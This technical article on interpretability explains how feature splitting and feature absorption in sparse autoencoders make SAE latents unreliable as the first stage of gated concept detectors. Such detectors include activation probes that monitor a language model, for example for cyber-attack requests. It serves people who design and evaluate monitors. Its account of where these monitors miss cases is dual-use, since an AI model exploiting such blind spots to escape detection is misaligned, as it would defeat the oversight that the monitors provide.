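# Feature Absorption and Feature Splitting in Sparse Autoencoders as a Hazard for Gated Concept Detectors

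## Sparse autoencoders, concept hierarchies and gated detectors

A gated concept detector is a monitor that reads a language model's internal state in stages. It checks for a broad concept, such as cyber attacks, and runs its detectors for narrower ones, such as phishing or password cracking, only if the broad check is positive. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem a convenient source of such checks because they are networks that break a model's internal state down into thousands or millions of units, many of which respond to one recognisable concept. Feature splitting and feature absorption can make these units unreliable as checks. In splitting, several narrow units divide a general concept between them. In absorption, a general unit fails to fire on some of its own cases because a more specific unit fires instead. If that general unit is the broad check, the narrower detectors don't run in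 those cases.

### Activations and concept directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results on concept detection for Llama-3-8B, an open model whose activations have 4,096 entries at each of 32 layers.

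Most work on detecting concepts in activations rests on a conjecture, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a model represents many concepts as directions in the space of activations, so that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of whatever concepts are present. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, write this as

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

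where $x$ is the activation, $d_i$ the direction of concept $i$, $f_i \ge 0$ the strength with which that concept is present, and $b$ a constant offset. For any one token nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. The concepts far outnumber the entries of $x$, so their directions cannot all stand at right angles and they interfere with one another a little. Researchers call this overlap superposition.

A concept that the model represents in this way is a feature. Models may not really consist of features, though the equation is written as if they do. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) left open whether features are fundamental or a convenient description after the fact.

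### How a sparse autoencoder works

A researcher can observe $x$ but not the directions or the strengths. An SAE tries to recover both from a very large number of activations, without any labels. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each row of $W_{enc}$ is a direction. The encoder takes the dot product of each row with the activation $x$, adds a bias, and passes the resulting score through a function $\sigma$ that turns low scores into zero. In the simplest SAEs, $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces only negative numbers with zero. Each nonzero score multiplies the matching column of $W_{dec}$, and the sum of these scaled columns, plus a bias, is the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A latent is one row of the encoder together with its column of the decoder. It fires, or is active, when its score after $\sigma$ is above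 zero. The number of latents, called the dictionary size or width, is normally much larger than the number of entries in $x$.

With that many latents there are countless ways to rebuild an activation, and most of them would mean nothing to a human reader. Training therefore rewards solutions that use few latents at a time. The loss that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give for the basic design is

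$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the strengths of all active latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. L1 is a proxy for the number of active latents, which is what one would rather control. That number, averaged over many inputs, is the SAE's L0, and a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Gao and colleagues point out that L1 approximates the count imperfectly and also pushes every positive activation towards zero.

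Two later designs deal with the count directly. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own learned threshold. Scores above the threshold pass unchanged, and scores below it become zero. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of this kind with a penalty on L0 itself. L0 changes in whole-number steps as a threshold moves, so they had to train the thresholds with an approximate gradient. A TopK SAE fixes L0 at $k$ by keeping the $k$ highest scores and zeroing the others, so it needs no sparsity penalty and trains on reconstruction error alone. A latent can therefore be zeroed just because others scored higher. Bolik and colleagues note that under a fixed $k$ every newly active latent forces another one off.

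Dictionaries have grown a great deal. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The open SAEs that researchers now download are mostly mid-sized. Those that He and colleagues trained for the small model Qwen3-1.7B have widths of 16,000 and 65,000, with an L0 of 80 or 160. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the guide to one such release, lists widths from 16,000 to a million and recommends 64,000 or 256,000 for most purposes, with an L0 of 30 to 60. At a width of 64,000 and an L0 of 50, fewer than one latent in a thousand fires on a given token.

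Bricken and colleagues used the word "feature" for the learned units as well. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which documents an earlier set of open SAEs, calls the units latents to distinguish them from the concepts that supposedly make up the model's activations, and the glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) makes the same distinction. In this usage, features belong to the language model and latents to the SAE. The loss has no term for concepts, so a label such as "starts with S" is a guess from the texts on which the latent fired. A feature can be present in an activation while the latent with the matching label stays at zero.

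### Linear probes, precision and recall

A linear probe starts from the other end, with a concept that somebody has chosen. The researcher collects examples with the concept and examples without it, runs them through the language model, and fits a linear classifier to the activations:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot x + b)$$

The sigmoid maps the score to a value between 0 and 1, and the probe fires when that value exceeds a threshold. Abdelwahab and colleagues built such probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, using between 8,296 and 15,350 examples per concept and a threshold of 0.5. They wanted a method that needs little enough compute to monitor many concepts while a model is in normal use. They objected that users of SAEs cannot specify in advance which concepts the SAE will find.

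A probe and the encoder half of a ReLU or JumpReLU latent do nearly the same arithmetic. Both take one dot product, add an offset and apply a cut-off, but they are trained differently. Training fits a probe's direction to labels for one concept, whereas it fits a latent's direction so that thousands of latents together reconstruct activations with a low sparsity penalty.

Two numbers describe how well either of them detects a concept. Precision is the share of firings that are correct, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the detector fires. Suppose 100 tokens in a test set carry a concept, and a detector fires on 80 tokens, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 60/80, or 0.75, and its recall is 60/100, or 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two,

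$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which comes to 0.67 here. For latents the balance depends on how sparse the SAE is. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested latents that seemed to track the first letter of a word and found that SAEs with low L0 tend to have latents of high precision and low recall, while high L0 goes with the reverse. F1 weighs the two kinds of error alike, which suits a detector that works alone. It suits a gate less well, since a false alarm there wastes a little computation and a miss can hide everything behind it.

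### Parent and child concepts

Chanin and colleagues define a hierarchy of features by implication. A parent feature is present whenever its child is. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of the word "short", because "short" always starts with S. Many other words also start with S, so the relation does not hold in reverse.

Language models seem to represent hierarchies of this kind. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) tested whether a linear map could identify a concept's parent from the concept's activation, using chains such as Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia. They kept only relations that the model could already answer correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps picked the right parent in 52% of test cases for research topics and 93% for organisations, with locations, persons and organisms in between. Some errors affected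 one level of a chain but not another. For example, the maps wrongly placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but correctly placed it in Eastern Asia.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier result by Park and colleagues that a child concept's vector is its parent's vector plus a part specific to the child. The vector for "corgi" would be the vector for "dog" plus whatever sets a corgi apart from other dogs. If that is right, an activation that represents a corgi also contains the direction for "dog", so the signal is present even when a dog detector misses it.

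### What a gated cascade is and what it saves

A gate is a detector whose firing determines whether further detectors run. A cascade is a sequence in which each stage sees only the inputs that the previous stage let through. Paul Viola and Michael Jones used a cascade in 2001 to find faces in photographs. Any one of its simple classifiers could permanently reject a patch of the image. Programs that sort documents into large trees of topics work similarly because, as *Embedding Feature Selection for Large-scale Hierarchical Classification* (2017) explains, once a document has gone into the science branch, the program has to consider only the topics within science.

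With 50 parent concepts, 100 children under each, and one dot product per detector, running every detector takes 50 + 5,000 = 5,050 dot products per token. If two parents fire on an average token, a cascade runs the 50 parents and the 200 children of those two, which takes 250 dot products, or about 5% as many. In general, with $P$ parents, $C$ children under each and $a$ parents firing on average, the cascade takes $P + aC$ dot products instead of $P + PC$. Real hierarchies can be much wider at the bottom. The tree of locations that Sakata and colleagues used has 5, 22, 263 and 27,971 entries at successive levels below its root.

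A gate can save little computation, however, when the detectors are linear. With activations of 4,096 entries, all 5,050 dot products take about 21 million multiplications per token, while a model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion. The full set of detectors would therefore add about 0.25% to the model's computation.

The case for a gate is stronger when the step behind it uses a lot of compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes such a cascade for detecting requests for help with cyber attacks. A probe reads activations that the model has already computed, so it adds almost no compute. The cascade accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends only the prompts in between to a second language model. It had a lower test loss than the second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used alone, at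 roughly a fiftieth of the inference cost.

Gating also reduces false alarms. If each of 5,000 child detectors fires wrongly on one token in a thousand, running them all produces an average of five false alarms per token, while running only 200 produces 0.2. The 0.2 figure assumes that false alarms are spread evenly across all texts. They probably cluster on texts close to the concept, where the parent also fires, which would make the reduction smaller.

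A cascade can also be not worth using. *WebOverlay* (2026), a paper on software that finds overlays on web pages, reports testing low-compute screening models in front of a better detector on 2,364 pages. The settings that kept nearly all the true overlays also forwarded nearly all the pages, and halving the number of pages forwarded lost about a third of the overlays. The paper recommends using a cascade only when the gate takes almost no compute and also ranks inputs well, and otherwise running the better detector on everything.

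### Latents and probes as gates

With SAE latents and linear probes as the available parts, three arrangements are of practical interest.

| Gate | Detectors behind it | What runs on every token | What a silent gate saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | Child latents | The whole SAE encoder | Only work done after encoding |
| Parent latent | Child probes | The SAE encoder, or the parents' rows of it | The child probes |
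| Parent probe | Child probes | The parent probes | The child probes |

The entry for child latents follows from the encoder equation. An ordinary SAE multiplies the activation by the whole of $W_{enc}$ in one operation, so it computes the children's scores along with the parent's. Gating can then save only later steps, such as storing the children's scores, passing them to another program or showing them to a human reviewer. Muchane and colleagues built an SAE with a different architecture that computes child latents only when their parent is active.

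Gating child probes with a parent latent avoids running some of them, but an encoder of width 16,000 performs 16,000 dot products, about three times as many as running all 5,050 detectors in the example. It is therefore not worth running the full SAE only to skip probes. The arrangement makes sense if the SAE is already running for another purpose, or if the operator computes only the encoder's 50 parent rows. Computing only those rows works for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, where each latent depends on its own row, bias and threshold, but not for TopK SAEs, where whether a latent fires depends on the scores of all the others. Parent probes avoid these complications but require labelled examples for every parent.

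All three arrangements assume that the domain of each classifier encompasses the domains of its children. *Probabilistic Modeling of Progressive Filtering* (2016), a study of cascades for sorting documents, states this assumption explicitly. It is true by definition for concepts but has to be tested for trained detectors, and general latents in SAEs are known to miss some of their cases. *A Route Confidence Evaluation Method for Reliable Hierarchical Text Categorization* (2012) describes the consequence for document sorting as the "blocking problem", in which a classifier high in the tree wrongly rejects a document and the sorting stops there, however good the classifiers further down are.

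The quantity to watch is therefore each child's gate recall, the share of that child's occurrences on which its parent's gate fires. Nobody appears to have published it for a cascade that uses absorbed SAE latents as gates, so any estimate has to combine measurements of the latents with calculation.

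## How one latent becomes several as the dictionary grows

A parent latent can serve as a gate only if the dictionary contains one, which depends partly on the dictionary's width. Because of feature splitting, a concept with a single latent in a small dictionary often has several narrower latents in a larger dictionary trained on the same activations.

### Base64 and San Francisco

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues described splitting in SAEs for a one-layer language model. One of their examples was base64, an encoding that writes data as strings of letters and digits. Their 512-latent dictionary had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three, and the 16,384-latent dictionary had many more.

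Of the three latents, one fired mostly on letters in base64 strings and another mostly on digits. The third's pattern was unclear until Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. The strings on which it fired most strongly turned out to encode ordinary text, while the top strings for the other two did not. Together the three seemed to cover everything the original latent had covered. The researchers had already studied one of the three in detail as a base64 detector and had wondered why it missed some base64 strings.

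Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found the same splitting in a much larger model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. A "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also had latents for concepts the smallest had missed, including a group of earthquake latents near the San Francisco ones. Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often it appeared in the training data. They estimated that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

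The operator of a cascade needs a wide dictionary to get latents for rare child concepts, but a wide dictionary is also the most likely to split the parent concept into several latents.

### Counting splits

Examples like these don't show how common splitting is. To count splits, Chanin and colleagues used k-sparse probing, which tests how well a handful of latents can detect a concept together. Their concepts were the first letters of words, where anyone can check the right answer. The procedure for one letter is:

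1. Fit a logistic classifier for the letter on all the latents, with an L1 penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero.
2. Keep the *k* latents with the largest weights.
3. Fit an ordinary logistic classifier on those *k* latents alone and compute its F1 score on held-out words.
4. Raise *k* by one and repeat.

If adding a latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, Chanin and colleagues count a split, because the new latent probably carries part of the concept that the others lacked. They chose 0.03 after looking at clear cases, in which F1 rose by 0.05 to 0.1.

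The letter "L" is one of the clear cases of feature splitting. Gemma Scope, Google's set of open SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, includes a layer 0 dictionary with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105. Two of its latents align with the linear probe for "starts with L". Latent 7112 fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that begin with a capital, as in "LIFT". F1 jumps when a probe for "L" uses two latents instead of one, but it hardly changes for "N" in the same dictionary.

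A rough calculation shows how lopsided such a split can be. Suppose, for illustration, that 85% of the "L" tokens are lowercase and that each latent catches all of its own cases and nothing else. Latent 7112 alone then has a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.92. Both latents together have an F1 of 1, a rise of 0.08, which is within the range that Chanin and colleagues saw.

The same arithmetic means the count can miss small splits. A latent with a recall of 0.95 and no false alarms already has an F1 of 0.974, so no further latent can add 0.03. The parent's latent could therefore stop firing on a child concept that makes up 5% of the parent's cases without the count registering a split. If a parent has 100 children, most of them will each make up less than 5% of its cases.

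Across the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues found more splits per letter at lower L0. A higher L0 is only a partial remedy, because the "L" dictionary split the letter despite a fairly high L0, and a high L0 tends to lower precision.

### Whether the general latent survives

A general latent can still act as the gate if it survives beside the narrower latents and keeps firing on their cases. But the narrower latents may replace it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. Narrower latents also replaced the general base64 latent in the dictionary of 4,096 latents.

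After a replacement, a gate on any one of the narrower latents covers only part of the concept. In the "L" calculation, a gate on latent 7112 has an average recall of 0.85 across the parent concept, but the missing 15% falls entirely on some of the children. The gate would run a detector for "lemon" every time the word appeared in lowercase (a gate recall of 1) and would never run a detector for "Lisbon" (a gate recall of 0).

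An operator can gate on several latents at once, but has to find them first, and together they may not match the parent latent exactly. Bricken and colleagues saw latents merge as well as split between one dictionary size and the next, so the pattern was more complicated than a tree.

Theory also gives reason to doubt that a general latent will survive intact. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies an idealised L1 training problem in which the encoder always finds the best latent strengths for each activation. In that setting, a dictionary cannot be optimal if its "labrador" latent fires only when its "dog" latent also fires, unless the two have the same direction. Two stable arrangements remain. In one, every kind of dog has its own latent and the general one disappears, which is splitting. In the other, the "dog" latent stays but fires only for dogs that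 have no latent of their own, which is absorption, the harmful form of splitting.

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on text like the SAE's training data. Some pairs did violate it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For instance, one latent for French loan words fired so widely on French text that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. So two latents can behave as parent and child on one kind of text and not on another. However, the condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary, and the theory leaves out the restrictions of a real encoder.

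Even when a broad latent remains, it may fit the concept poorly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. For each letter, they took the narrowest latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. Its firings matched the letter in only 5% of cases. Most of these latents were too broad. The one for "b", for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", as if it detected a "b" somewhere near the start. A gate can tolerate such extra firings. The 70% floor is more worrying, because a latent can meet it and still miss up to 30% of the letter's tokens.

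### Moving a gate to a wider dictionary

Latent numbers are arbitrary, so latent 7112 in another dictionary will represent something unrelated. An operator who moves to a wider dictionary therefore has to search for the old gate's counterpart. If the concept has split, the closest match can work poorly as a gate despite a good score.

Suppose a narrower dictionary had a single latent for "L", and the operator now switches to the one with latents 7112 and 7657. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised split of this kind, in which each new latent keeps the old one's decoder direction and strength but fires on only its own share of the inputs. If the operator compares decoder directions, each new latent has a cosine similarity of 1 with the old one, even though it covers only part of the concept.

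Comparing when the latents fire works better. In the idealised split, this similarity equals the square root of the new latent's share of the old one's energy, where energy means the average squared activation. If lowercase tokens hold 85% of it, then

$$\sqrt{0.85} \approx 0.92 \ \text{ for latent 7112}, \qquad \sqrt{0.15} \approx 0.39 \ \text{ for latent 7657.}$$

An operator who picks the best match gets a high match score, 0.92, but the resulting gate misses every capital "L". Suvorikova and colleagues propose dividing each old latent's energy among all its possible counterparts. In this example, their method would return shares of 85% and 15%, which would at least show that a second latent is involved. In a full dictionary, the shares would be less clear-cut because all the latents compete for the same energy.

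Choosing the gate again avoids the problem. This requires running k-sparse probing on the new dictionary with labelled examples of the parent, then checking recall separately for each child. The number of latents needed for one parent doesn't predict the number needed for another. In the Gemma Scope dictionary, "N" needed one latent and "L" needed two.

### Is there a right size?

Chanin and colleagues consider splitting "not necessarily problematic", since a person can still identify the parts, and for some purposes separate latents for "L" and "l" are more useful than one. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a similar view from Cunningham and colleagues, who interpreted context-specific variants of an apostrophe latent as finer units, each with one meaning.

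Some evidence supports the benign view. Bricken and colleagues found that narrower latents corresponded to differences in what the model predicted. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose favoured general continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for machine-learning text favoured "dataset" and "classifier". They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set. If so, finding the correct size matters less than it seems, and a small dictionary would be a natural place to look for gates.

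*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* argues that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features. It tests small dictionaries for gaps by stitching, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. Latents unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error, so they captured information the smaller SAE had missed. Between GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger one's latents (about 43%) were of this kind, including one that fired on "make sure". A small dictionary therefore omits many features, and some parent concepts may be among them.

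Large dictionaries have the opposite fault. They can learn combinations of independent features, as the paper illustrates with coloured shapes. Given three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can have six latents and represent a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with just one. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, using one latent instead of two lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to √2, or about 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours combinations even when colour and shape are independent. A gate for "blue" would then need three latents, one for each blue shape.

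Real latents show signs of such combinations. A second SAE, trained on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, broke an "Albert Einstein" latent into parts including scientists, famous people, German and words with a capital "E". The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in those directions. The paper recommends trying several widths and keeping whichever suits the task. It covered two models and no very large SAEs.

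The result hardest to reconcile with the benign view of splitting comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 small's activations for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The correct name comes either first or second in the opening pair, so two latents would be enough to record its position. The SAEs used ten or more. Each fired on a small set of sentences, and these sets had little overlap and no clear meaning. The paper calls this over-splitting.

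Overfitting doesn't fully explain over-splitting, because SAEs with other random seeds or other training data produced similar latents more often than chance would. Makelov and colleagues also built a toy problem with two clouds of points, where two latents would seem ideal. A dictionary of 1,000 partly random latents had a lower loss than the best pair, whatever the strength of the sparsity penalty. They add that over-splitting need not be a failure, since a two-valued property may not belong in the sparsest description of the model's state. It is still bad for a gate, because somebody reading examples can recognise capital and lowercase "L" as two halves of one concept, but can't recognise ten latents that mean nothing individually as parts of one.

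Dorrell's theory gives little reason to expect splitting to stop by itself. With enough latents, the idealised problem has an optimal solution in which every data point has its own latent. Practical dictionaries are far smaller than that, but the result gives reason to doubt that an unlimited dictionary would converge on a natural set of features.

More recent evidence gives some support to the idea of a preferred dictionary size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared dictionaries of different sizes and training data for two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. Average recovery of features was highest at 65,000 and 131,000 latents. Between dictionaries trained on different datasets, 26% to 59% of features had a match, against at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity. Some features therefore seem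 not to be accidents of one training run. Even in the best pairing, 41% had no match, so an operator who retrains a dictionary on new data, even at a favourable size, has to check whether each gate still exists.

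## Why sparse training silences a general latent

A gate can keep its label and score well on most of its concept, yet never fire for some child concepts. Chanin and colleagues found a "starts with S" latent in Gemma Scope that did not fire on the word "short". They traced this failure to the pressure for sparsity and reproduced it in a toy model small enough to check by hand. When a child concept occurs only together with its parent, an SAE can lower its loss by adding the parent's direction to the child's latent and leaving the parent's latent off when the child is present. The child's latent has then absorbed the parent feature.

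### A toy model with four features

The toy model replaces a language model's activations with synthetic ones, so the true features are known. The four features are perpendicular directions of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space. One fires on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always with a strength of 1. Each activation is the sum of the directions of the features that fire on that input. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of these activations, using a very weak L1 penalty (λ = 0.00003).

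When the four features fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. Each latent's encoder picked out one feature, and its decoder wrote that feature's direction.

Chanin and colleagues then changed one thing. The second feature now fired only when the first did, though still on 5% of all inputs. That made the first feature a parent, present alone on 20% of inputs and together with its child on 5%. The SAE still learned clean latents for the two independent features, but the other two latents came out like this:

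| Latent | Fires when | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | The parent is present without the child | The parent's direction |
| Child's latent | The child is present | The parent's and the child's directions together |

Every activation is still reconstructed correctly, and someone inspecting the parent's latent would find little wrong with it. Its decoder direction is exactly the parent's, and it never fires when the parent is absent. Its recall for the parent concept is 0.20/0.25, or 0.80, which gives an F1 of 0.89. But the 20% of parent cases it misses are all the cases where the child is present, so its recall as a gate for this child is zero, which makes it useless for that purpose.

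The fault is in the parent latent's encoder and the child latent's decoder. One possible remedy for this mismatch is to make the encoder and decoder share weights.

### Why the loss favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss in a setting like this one. Let $f_1$ be the parent's direction and $f_2$ the child's. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

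- The parent's latent has encoder direction $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and decoder direction $f_1$.
- The child's latent has encoder direction $f_2$ and decoder direction $f_2 + \delta f_1$.

At δ = 0 each latent represents its own feature. At δ = 1 absorption is complete, as in the table above. The child never appears alone, so an input contains neither feature, the parent alone (with probability $p_{10}$), or both (with probability $p_{11}$).

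| Input | Probability | Parent's latent | Child's latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $p_{10}$ | 1 | 0 | $f_1$ |
| $f_1 + f_2$ | $p_{11}$ | $1-\delta$ | 1 | $(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$ |
| Neither | $p_{00}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row contains the whole mechanism. The parent's encoder subtracts δ when the child is present, and the child's decoder puts the same amount back. The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every δ. The average L1 cost of the two latents is

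$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

which falls steadily as δ rises. With the toy model's probabilities, $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, it drops from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Since the reconstruction error is zero throughout, nothing weighs against this saving, and even a tiny penalty is enough to favour absorption.

The proof assumes that the features are perpendicular and always have a strength of 1, and that the child never occurs without the parent. It also assumes that the SAE has no bias terms and that its other latents handle all other features perfectly. The proof covers only the solutions that δ describes. It shows that full absorption has the lowest loss among these, but it doesn't rule out a better solution elsewhere or show that training will find this one. The toy experiment, which has four features, provides evidence about whether training finds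 it.

Absorption often reduces the sparsity penalty by less than this calculation suggests, because many SAEs fix the length of every decoder column at 1, whereas the child's decoder direction at δ = 1 has length √2. In those SAEs, the child's latent must fire at √2 (about 1.41) to write the same vector. The penalty with full absorption is then 0.05 × 1.41 + 0.20, or about 0.27, so a little over half of the reduction remains. Dorrell shows that a later training loss, which penalises long columns instead of fixing their length, has the same optima up to scaling, so it does not remove the incentive for absorption.

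Dorrell's argument against a separate "labrador" latent beside a fully working "dog" latent needs neither perpendicular features nor constant strengths. A short calculation shows why. Let $z_p$ and $z_c$ be the activities of the parent's and the child's latents, $w_p$ and $w_c$ their decoder columns, each of length 1, and θ the angle between the columns. Now make a small change:

$$z_p \to z_p - \varepsilon z_c, \qquad w_c \to w_c + \varepsilon w_p$$

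The two changes cancel, so the reconstruction stays the same. Latents cannot take negative values, which would normally prevent the first change wherever the child's latent fires and the parent's does not. In a hierarchy there are no such inputs, so a small enough ε is always allowed. After rescaling the child's column to length 1, the L1 cost changes by about

$$-\varepsilon\,(1-\cos\theta)\,z_c$$

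on each input. This is a saving unless the two columns point the same way. A dictionary with separate, fully working latents for parent and child can therefore always be improved by a little absorption, provided the encoder is flexible enough to carry it out.

### Partial absorption

Real features vary in strength. To imitate this, Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary around 1 with a variance of 0.1 and left the child's fixed. The parent's latent then no longer fell silent on every input with the child. They published these sample readings:

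| Parent's true strength | Child's true strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 |

In partial absorption, the parent's latent fires weakly alongside a child's latent that has absorbed the parent's direction. The child's latent adds the two features' directions in a fixed ratio, so it can't represent a parent that is stronger on one input than on another. The parent's latent makes up the difference. This still incurs a lower sparsity penalty than keeping the two features fully separate.

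The readings fit the δ model closely. When the parent's strength falls from 1.00 to 0.90, the reading of its latent also falls by 0.10. An encoder direction of $f_1 - 0.78 f_2$ would produce this, since 1.00 − 0.78 = 0.22 and 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12. At a strength of 0.75 the result would be negative, so the ReLU returns zero. With δ = 0.78 and decoder columns of length 1, the child's latent should read √(1 + 0.78²) ≈ 1.27, which also matches the table.

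So the parent's latent fires alongside the child's only if the parent's strength is more than about 0.78 times the child's. A gate built on the parent's latent would miss inputs where the specific concept is strong and the general one is comparatively weak. In a real model, nobody can tell this ratio from a latent's label.

Whether a weak reading counts as firing also depends on the detector. If an operator raised the gate's threshold to 0.3 to avoid false alarms, the gate would miss all three inputs in the table that contain the child, but would still easily detect the parent alone. Other types of SAE could have the same effect even if the operator changes nothing. A JumpReLU latent with a learned threshold above 0.22 would output zero on all three inputs, and a TopK SAE could also discard the weak readings.

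### Loose hierarchies and TopK

Absorption can occur even when the child sometimes appears without the parent. In another version of the toy model, Chanin and colleagues made the child appear with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The parent's latent activated at 1.00 when the parent was alone and at 0.67 when the child was also present. The child's latent activated at 1.05 with the parent and at 0.95 without it. By the arithmetic above, δ is about 0.33.

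Absorption is weaker here because it now adds reconstruction error. When the child appears without its parent, an SAE in the δ model would reconstruct it as $f_2 + \delta f_1$, with a squared error of δ². The saving in sparsity is proportional to δ, so it outweighs this error when δ is small. Some absorption therefore still lowers the loss, but full absorption may not. A gate with a threshold of zero would have detected the child in this experiment. Few pairs of concepts in ordinary text are as strictly linked as a word and its first letter, but a strong correlation is evidently enough to weaken the parent's latent.

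Absorption also occurs without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues tested a batch TopK SAE, which keeps the highest scores across a batch of inputs so that each input has $k$ active latents on average. They used 12 perpendicular features: a parent that fired on 40% of inputs, a child that fired on 60% of those, and ten others that each fired independently on 15% of inputs. With $k = 2$, the SAE showed a clear absorption pattern for the parent and child.

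The likely reason is that the average input contains 0.40 + 0.24 + 10 × 0.15 = 2.14 features, slightly more than the two latents the SAE may use. Full absorption saves one latent on the 24% of inputs that contain the child, which lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90. In a TopK SAE, this frees room for other features and improves the reconstruction. With a $k$ of 3, this toy model would have had room for all its features on average, and the incentive for absorption would have been much weaker. Chanin and colleagues did not report testing this.

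### Whether a larger budget brings the parent back

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* considers that possibility and makes a more hopeful prediction. It proves that a large enough dictionary recovers the firing patterns of both parent and child concepts, as long as the family of concepts is common enough in the training data. The proof assumes no L1 penalty and a hard limit on the number of active latents, set to the number of features an input can contain.

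*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* also differs from Chanin and colleagues' proof in its assumptions about strengths. For exact reconstruction, the parent's latent must output $z_1 - \delta z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are now the true strengths of parent and child. This output must never be negative. If both strengths are always 1, any δ up to 1 meets this condition. But the paper allows the child to be stronger than the parent by any factor, and then no positive δ works on every input. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether the parent's strength has a floor relative to the child's. The partial absorption table suggests that the floor need not be strict, because the SAE there traded a small error at a strength of 0.75 for a sparser code on the other inputs.

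The theory predicts a dip at middling sizes. Take the concepts "pet", "dog" and "cat". If the dictionary devotes one latent to the family, that latent fires for all pets. If it devotes two, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no general latent remains. With three, the general latent can return. The paper tested this on Gemini Embedding 2, one of its two embedding models, using two-letter prefixes as the children of the prefix "a". It reports the recall of the "a" latent separately for each child:

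| Width | $k$ | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

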